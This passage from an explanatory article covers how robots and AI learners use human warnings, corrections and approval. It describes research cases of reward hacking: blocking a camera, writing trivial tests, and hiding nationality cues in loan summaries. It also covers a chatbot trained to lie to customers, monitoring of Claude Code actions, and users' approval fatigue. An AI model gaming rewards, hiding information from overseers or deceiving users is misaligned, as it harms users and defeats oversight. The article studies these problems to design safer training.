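In the second method, from *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner names a policy and asks to see a roll-out, which is a record of what happens when someone follows that policy. In a large class of worlds, regret over T steps grows as √T and the number of roll-out steps as log T. For a million steps, these are about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constant factors. However, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* points out that in the worst case both grow in proportion to T, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. Somebody must also produce the roll-out, which at a real stairwell would take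 a good simulator or an expendable robot.

Both methods assume a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that, given enough time, a robot could simply ask in every one of them, whereas a robot in the real world keeps encountering new states.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires the robot to measure distances between situations perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

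In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which a character should reach a coin. Learners in this game are known to pick up the wrong goal. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, a learner may learn to run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

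The researchers compared several rules for when the learner should ask a supervisor for help. Asking consistently improved its performance, but the rules that relied on the learner's internal state made it ask only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all.

A delivery robot could have the same blind spot. If every staircase in its training buildings was behind a closed door, the robot never had to learn to tell a drop from a dark carpet. An open stairwell might look familiar to it, and it would drive on without asking.

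Other changes are easier to notice than a coin in a new place, probably because they affect almost everything the robot does. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) reports reliable detection when a simulated robot's torso became heavier or gravity became five times as strong. Choosing the right action after detecting the change was harder. A robot with a teacher can leave that choice to the teacher, so it may only need to detect the change.

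Even a good detector produces false alarms. In the same experiments, the alarm was set to go off in 5 percent of ordinary situations. At that rate, a robot making one decision a second would ask for help unnecessarily 180 times an hour.

A detector built for one kind of change can also miss another. According to *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), a method that detects changes in how the world responds to actions cannot identify states that are merely new. The paper's own method improves detection by up to 17 percent over earlier methods.

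The designer also has to choose a rule for asking before knowing where the robot will need it. *YRC-Bench* (2025) provides a standard test of this problem, in which a program decides at every step whether a novice or an expert controls the novice's body. The program trains in one set of conditions and is tested in different ones, and using the expert's help lowers its score.

### Advice as a limited budget

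If the robot cannot judge when it needs advice, the teacher may be able to. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a teacher should spend a fixed number of pieces of advice. Their teachers and students were both programs. The teacher had already learned the task, and measured the importance of a state by how much the choice of action mattered there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

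Suppose the teacher at the stairwell rates moving left at 10, back and right at 0, and forward at −100. The importance is the highest rating minus the lowest, which is 110. In an empty corridor where the ratings range from 3 to 5, it is 2. A teacher that speaks only when the importance is at least 50 stays silent in the corridor and gives advice at the stairs.

Torrey and Taylor compared four strategies:

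| Strategy | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the student meets |
| Importance advising | In important states |
| Mistake correcting | In important states where the student has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | In important states where the teacher predicts a wrong action |

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Students generally learned faster when the teacher saved advice for important states, and faster still when they announced their intended actions and the teacher corrected mistakes. Announcing an action therefore makes advice more efficient and allows the teacher to give a warning.

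Predicting the student's action worked almost as well as knowing it when the predictions were accurate enough. In one pairing, the teacher predicted correctly 79 percent of the time, and predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting. In another, accuracy was only 61 percent, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. The strategies differed less in Mountain Car, where actions were harder to predict and single moves mattered less.

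The experiments measured how fast the students learned and did not count serious mistakes. The budget covers only advice, and the teacher still has to watch every step to find the important moments. A human teacher would therefore talk less but save no time.

A robot may also stop following advice if its initial ratings are too high. Suppose all four moves at the stairwell start with a rating of 20, and the teacher sends the robot left for a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rating for left drops to 15, so the robot then prefers the three moves it has not tried, including the one over the edge. Torrey and Taylor avoided this by starting with low ratings.

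### Exploring only while someone is watching

A robot can also adapt to its teacher's attention. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It already has a reliable way to handle cups but is looking for a faster one. If it experiments while its owner is out, it may break some glass.

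The method extends the policy shaping of Griffith and colleagues. While a person is watching, the robot has a 50 percent chance of trying an action the person has not seen, and otherwise prefers actions with more "good" labels than "bad" ones. When nobody is watching, it keeps to those actions.

In a simulation, a robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without pushing it off. Each run had 100 attempts, and a program played the teacher. When the teacher watched only two sessions of ten attempts, the new method earned 44 percent more reward in total than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage shrank to 26 percent when the teacher watched half the time, and to 6 percent when it watched throughout.

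The test with a real robot arm was less conclusive. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues analysed results from ten of the 14 participants. Over the first 20 attempts, the new method earned slightly more reward, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation, the advantage was about 14 percent, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085).

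The researchers told the robot whether anyone was watching. A real robot would have to work this out itself, and could mistake someone facing it for someone paying attention. The method also goes back to ordinary exploration when the robot has no approved action for a situation, even if nobody is there. A delivery robot alone at a stairwell should stop and send a query instead.

Moving risky experiments to supervised periods helps only if the supervisor can step in. In the cup experiment, the robot announced the direction of each push, but people judged the push only after it had happened. They could not stop the robot from pushing the first cup off the table, though their feedback could teach it not to do so again.

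### When people approve without looking

A query protects the robot only if the teacher reads it, and a teacher who is asked too often may stop reading. This happened with Claude Code, a software agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code. It originally asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", with users approving requests they had hardly read.

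Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

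Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a robot's owner. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, the figure fell from 17 to 5 percent among the same kind of people doing the same kind of work, which suggests that the number of requests mattered.

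If teachers of robots behaved similarly, a robot could become safer by asking less often. Suppose 10 of a delivery robot's next 1,000 moves are harmful. If it asks about every move and the teacher catches 5 percent of the harmful ones, the teacher prevents 0.5 harmful moves on average. If it asks about only 40 moves, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the teacher catches 17 percent of those, the average rises to about 1.4. In both cases most of the harmful moves would still happen, which would be unacceptable near an open stairwell.

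How a robot asks may matter too. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of single requests. People seem to examine plans more closely, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Frye and Feige's robot asks the teacher to choose between two actions, and Plaut and colleagues' mentor has to name an action. Neither question invites an automatic "yes", although a tired teacher could get into the habit of answering "either". Frye and Feige used a program as the teacher, so their experiments cannot show how long a person would stay attentive.

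Anthropic now uses a classifier by default for many users to check each of the agent's actions and block those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's working environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. The classifier let through 116 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11 percent, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

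## When is it better to learn from what actually happened?

A warning depends on the teacher's prediction, which may be wrong. Once the robot has acted, it and the teacher can both see the result. If a mistake is easy to fix, waiting for it may take less work than checking every move in advance, and the robot may learn something from it that it wouldn't learn from any warning.

### Undoing cheap mistakes

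If the delivery robot takes a wrong turn in an empty corridor, the teacher can send it back. In a later version of Sophie's kitchen, Sophie responded to punishment by reversing its last action where possible. According to Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, in *Interaction is more beneficial in complex reinforcement learning problems*, Sophie could put back a bowl it had picked up too early, but could not take eggs out of the batter or rescue them from a hot oven. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, found that people use praise and punishment differently, and that a robot can learn more efficiently and robustly if it also interprets them differently.

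Stahlhut and colleagues tested undo on its own. Simulated arms with one, two or three joints had to learn to reach a goal that kept changing position, with a program as the teacher:

1. The arm makes a move that includes some random variation.
2. With a fixed probability, it asks the teacher whether the move was good.
3. If the move took the hand further from the goal, the teacher says no, and the arm goes back and tries another move.
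4. If the teacher approves, the arm keeps the move and learns from it.

When the arm undoes a move, it saves time by not continuing from a bad position. But it learns nothing from that move, so it can make the same mistake again.

Stahlhut and colleagues trained each arm with 22 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Undo gave the one-joint arm no clear advantage. The arms with two and three joints learned faster with undo under every combination, but the benefit almost disappeared when the settings were already good. In a more detailed test of the two-joint arm, asking the teacher about 10 percent of moves was enough to help, and asking about more than 30 percent added little. A teacher can therefore ignore most moves when mistakes are reversible, but this would be reckless near a stairwell, where a robot could fall.

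Undo also requires less knowledge from the teacher, who only has to see whether the last movement helped. To guide an arm in advance, the teacher has to know which of its many possible movements are suitable.

Correcting mistakes afterwards can save a lot of time. Over 1,000 moves, SPARC's pauses take about 33 minutes. If 5 percent of the moves are wrong turns and each takes 10 seconds to reverse, undoing them takes about 8 minutes. Pausing would save time only if more than 20 percent of the moves were wrong.

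### Practice at getting out of trouble

If a teacher always corrects a robot early, the robot may not know what to do once something has gone wrong. Suppose the delivery robot is learning to push a trolley through a narrow doorway, and the teacher straightens the trolley whenever it begins to turn. The first time the robot works alone, the trolley jams against the door frame. The robot has never been in this position or seen anyone back out of it.

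Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, deliberately collected examples of recovery. They taught a two-armed robot to put a shirt on a hanger, seal a container and pack a burger into a takeaway box. The robot first learned from complete human demonstrations. It then worked on its own until failure seemed imminent, when a person took over and followed two rules:

1. Bring the robot back to a familiar position, then complete the current part of the task.
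2. End the attempt there, so that the robot does not go on to later parts of the task from a position it reached only with help.

The robot was trained to imitate the person's movements but not its own movements just before the takeover, so it learned to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

People seldom demonstrate recovery unless asked. When Hu and colleagues dropped the first rule in a simulated assembly task, the recordings contained 3 to 10 times as much correction as recovery. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.68 percent of episodes included any recovery.

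After five hours of data collection, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 attempts. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and set-ups, so the comparison is rough. In Hu and colleagues' own tests on the shirt task, RaC needed at most half as much data as learning only from complete demonstrations. It also consistently did better than HG-DAgger, in which corrections continue the task from wherever the robot went wrong.

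Hu and colleagues say the advantage arises because returning to the start is easier to learn than finishing the task, and each return gives the robot another chance. A shirt can lie on a table in many ways and still be ready for another attempt, but it has to fit the hanger in one particular way.

Suppose each attempt to get the trolley through the doorway succeeds with probability q, and the robot recovers from a failed attempt with probability v. If it can keep trying, its overall chance of success is

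q / (1 − (1 − q) × v)

If q is 0.5 and the robot can't recover from failures, it succeeds half the time. If it can recover from 90 percent of failures, it succeeds about 91 percent of the time, even though its chance of getting through the doorway on a single attempt is the same. The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder.

The extra attempts take time, and in the simulated task, successful runs were longest on average with RaC. Hu and colleagues also found that success rates rose along with the number of recoveries per successful run. However, the robot had more training data of every kind by the later rounds, so the recoveries may not have caused all of the improvement.

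Recovery training can also teach a robot to back away when nothing is wrong. In the headset experiments with PHIL, robots that had learned from late corrections often did this. Recovery training probably helps most when the robot's sensors can detect the trouble, as they can when a trolley stops moving. If the trouble looks much like normal progress, the robot may learn to back up in both situations. Hu and colleagues counted recoveries but did not report how many were unnecessary.

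A robot could reduce this problem by treating a correction as a comparison. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, argues that a correction may be better than what the robot was about to do without being the best possible behaviour. Backing the trolley out is better than pushing harder against the door frame, but worse than driving straight through. Wang tested this on 876 corrections by 120 people. Comparing each correction with the robot's original plan helped a program infer the person's goal, and comparing moments before the takeover helped it predict when people would step in. Wang did not test whether a robot trained this way makes fewer unnecessary recoveries.

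RaC supports letting a robot get into trouble but not letting it cause harm, because the person takes over before the failure is complete. The delivery robot could practise backing away from a position one metre short of the stairs, but if it fell down them and was destroyed, it would learn nothing about recovery.

### When the teacher is wrong

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a building with 110 routes it has never tried. Ten of them lead to an accident, and the other 100 are useful shortcuts. The teacher objects to 80 percent of the dangerous routes and, by mistake, to 10 percent of the safe ones.

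| | Teacher objects | Teacher does not object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous routes | 8 accidents prevented | 2 dangers missed |
| 100 safe routes | 10 false alarms | 90 short cuts available |

Suppose the robot loses 100 points in each accident and then learns to avoid that route, while each short cut saves it 1 point a day. If every objection blocks a route permanently, the robot has two accidents and loses 200 points, plus 10 points a day because false alarms block useful short cuts. If it tries every route and learns from the results, it has ten accidents and loses 1,000 points, but keeps all the short cuts.

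The blocks therefore save 800 points at first, but the lost short cuts cancel this saving after 80 days. If each accident lost the robot 10,000 points, cancelling the saving would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. Permanent blocks are therefore a good way to prevent serious accidents, such as falls down open stairwells, but not minor damage such as scratched paint.

As with action pruning, the robot cannot correct a false alarm that blocks a route. Suppose one of the short cuts runs through a service door and is worth 4 points per trip, but the teacher mistakes the door for an alarmed fire exit and blocks it.

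Now suppose the teacher lets the robot go through the door and then enters a punishment of −10. The trip also earned 4 points, so the total reward is −6. With a starting rating of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the rating of the door drops to −3. If the robot tries the door again and the teacher does not repeat the mistake, the rating rises to

−3 + 0.5 × (4 + 3) = 0.5

A third trip raises it to 2.25, so the robot's own experience has outweighed the mistake.

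This works only if the robot tries the door again. A robot that never explored would avoid it forever after one mistaken punishment. The teacher also has to stop making the mistake, because a punishment after every trip would push the rating towards −6. Stahlhut and colleagues warn that even an expert may be consistently wrong in some situations.

The teacher that Stahlhut and colleagues used approved only moves that did not take the hand further from the goal, but an arm sometimes has to move away first because its joints can bend only so far. An arm that always obeyed would undo every such move and never reach the goal. The researchers therefore let the arm ask about at most 99 percent of its moves, so that it could occasionally continue after a move the teacher would have rejected.

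In that case, the signal came after the action and still kept the robot from discovering a good action. So a mistaken signal before or after an action can do lasting damage if it stops the robot from finding out where an action leads. A warning the robot can ignore carries less of this risk than a veto or an undo. If testing a warning is too dangerous for the robot, someone can review old blocks or try the blocked routes in a simulator.

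### Judging an answer by its consequences

Researchers who train language models, programs that generate text, also have to choose whether to judge a model's answers by their predicted results or their actual ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. The rating comes after the answer but usually before anyone has acted on it. A person who rates shopping advice, for example, has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well.

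In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the model can raise its rating by making that prediction too optimistic. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and gains 0. If it lies, the customer expects a benefit of 1 but ends up with −1. The lie therefore scores 1 point higher than the truth when the rating is based on what the customer expects, but 1 point lower when it is based on what the customer gets.

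Liang and colleagues therefore showed the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a list of their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A simulator reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
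4. The customer compares the service with that of another chatbot, and the preferred conversation becomes training data.

The simulator's prediction may be wrong, but it does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by misleading the simulator. Standard RLHF leaves out the third step.

In these simulations, as chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied but actually benefited less. When chatbots were trained with hindsight, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

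| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid 1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost 800 scored 0.8. The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product.

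People could not tell the two chatbots apart by first impressions, and only the outcome revealed which one had misled them. But the fact that evaluators learned from the outcome was already in the product list. An evaluator who could check the list might have caught the lie before anyone bought anything. The study did not include such a group, so it shows that evaluators need to know the facts, but not that they always have to wait for the consequences.

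### Approving a step without looking at its result

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the opposite. It addresses reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one, and each may look harmless on its own.

One test uses a simple simulated world in which a learner should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The learner earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20, the intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

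An ordinary learner discovers the trick because the reward for the second box raises the rating of blocking the camera. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the term for future reward, γ max Q(s′, a′), from the learning rule and replaces it with the approval of an overseer, who has the role of the teacher. The rating of an action then moves towards

r + approval(s, a)

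The overseer judges how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. So the learner has no incentive to do it, even if the overseer has never thought of the trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines published results in which the ordinary learner used the trick 91.5 percent of the time and the intended solution 7.7 percent of the time. The learner trained with MONA never used the trick and chose the intended solution 99.9 percent of the time.

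Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two tasks. In the first, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both models received the same rewards for each step, and their training differed only in whether the program's success could influence how the model learned to write tests.

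In the second task, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the difference. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision.

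MONA limits what the learner can discover. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it. Frye and Feige's learner in the garden, by contrast, could outperform its teacher because the teacher saw how its sequences of moves turned out. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but suggest it for future systems whose strategies people may not be able to understand.

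### Why both findings can be true

The two methods deal with different kinds of cheating. The chatbot's lie about the television takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. *MONA three month later* describes MONA as similar to RLHF, because both reward individual steps that a person approves of. The problem that Liang and colleagues found therefore applies to MONA too, and it will reward a lie that misleads the overseer.

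Hindsight also has a weakness when the learner can influence the measurement of the result. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The model went back to hiding hints about nationality in its summaries, because the copy picked them up and made more "correct" decisions. For the same reason, *MONA three month later* warns overseers against basing approval on a highly accurate forecast of the result.

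The better signal is the one that is harder for the learner to corrupt. A chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television, but not the television's resolution. The learner in the box task can change what the camera sees. A delivery robot could face both situations. A sensor at the foot of the stairs gives reliable evidence of a fall, so its result is worth learning from. But if the robot earns reward whenever a scanner registers a parcel, it may learn to carry the same parcel past the scanner twice. A teacher who judged each step in advance would have no reason to approve taking a delivered parcel away again.

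MONA also needs an overseer with good judgement at every step, which takes a lot of resources. Heath tried replacing the overseer with a program trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the learner never cheated, but it used the intended solution only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the learner for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. A learner that rarely completes a task also has few chances to cheat at it, so the result does not show that automatic approval is safe.

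### Good results from bad decisions

A robot can learn the wrong lesson even from results that nobody has tampered with. Suppose the delivery robot can save 2 points by driving fast past the stairwell, with a 1 percent chance of a fall that loses it 1,000. On average, it loses 10 − 2 = 8 points per trip. But it has about a 61 percent chance of making 50 trips without falling, and until it falls, every result makes the risky route look better. A teacher who understands the danger could reject the route on the first trip.

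*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a related problem in training language-model agents. When feedback is based only on results, the learner finds out what happened but not whether it could have anticipated it. A robot receives the same punishment whether it falls because it ignored a visible edge or because a solid-looking floor panel gave way, although it could have avoided only the first fall by looking ahead.

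*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses completed attempts to improve a language model's predictions. The model predicts what a task may require or what may go wrong, without access to an attempt. A version of the model that is given a completed attempt then evaluates this prediction word by word, and training brings the two versions closer together. A robot trained in a similar way might learn from one accident to recognise other dangerous places before reaching them. It would still need at least one accident, which could happen in a simulator.

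### Which signal suits which action?

For a single move, stopping harmful actions in advance is worth the cost if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × G + k

Here p is the share of moves that are harmful, c is the share of harmful moves that the teacher catches in time, and H is how much harm such a move does. On the other side, f is the share of harmless moves that the teacher stops by mistake, G is the value lost with each mistaken stop, and k is the value lost by checking a move.

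Suppose 1 percent of moves are harmful, and the teacher catches 80 percent of them but also stops 10 percent of the harmless ones. If G is 1 and k is 0.1, checking is worthwhile when the harm, H, exceeds about 25 points. If the teacher catches only 20 percent of harmful moves, H has to exceed about 100 points. When the robot can undo a mistake, H is only what the robot loses by going back, so it is usually better to wait. When a mistaken block is permanent, G includes every future benefit of the lost move, which makes early intervention harder to justify for minor harms.

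Speed matters because it changes c. A teacher who has no time to react catches nothing, however serious the danger. The teacher can still judge a recording afterwards, but that feedback helps only if the robot survives.

| Condition | Favours a signal before the action | Favours a signal after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The robot cannot get back to where it was | The robot can undo the action or practise recovering |
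| Cost of an error | One error costs more than many checks | An error costs a few seconds |
| Quality of the teacher's forecast | The teacher can recognise the danger in advance | Only the result shows whether the action was good |
| Speed | The teacher has time to respond | The action is over before the teacher can respond |
| Reliability of the measured result | The robot could tamper with the measurement or succeed by luck | The robot cannot influence the measurement |

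These conditions can conflict. If an action is fast, irreversible and hard to predict, neither a human warning nor a punishment will prevent the first harm, so the designer needs an automatic shield, a physical barrier or a slower robot. A single robot may also need both kinds of signal. The delivery robot's teacher could block the stairwell from the first day, but let the robot take wrong turns in the corridor and free a jammed trolley by itself.
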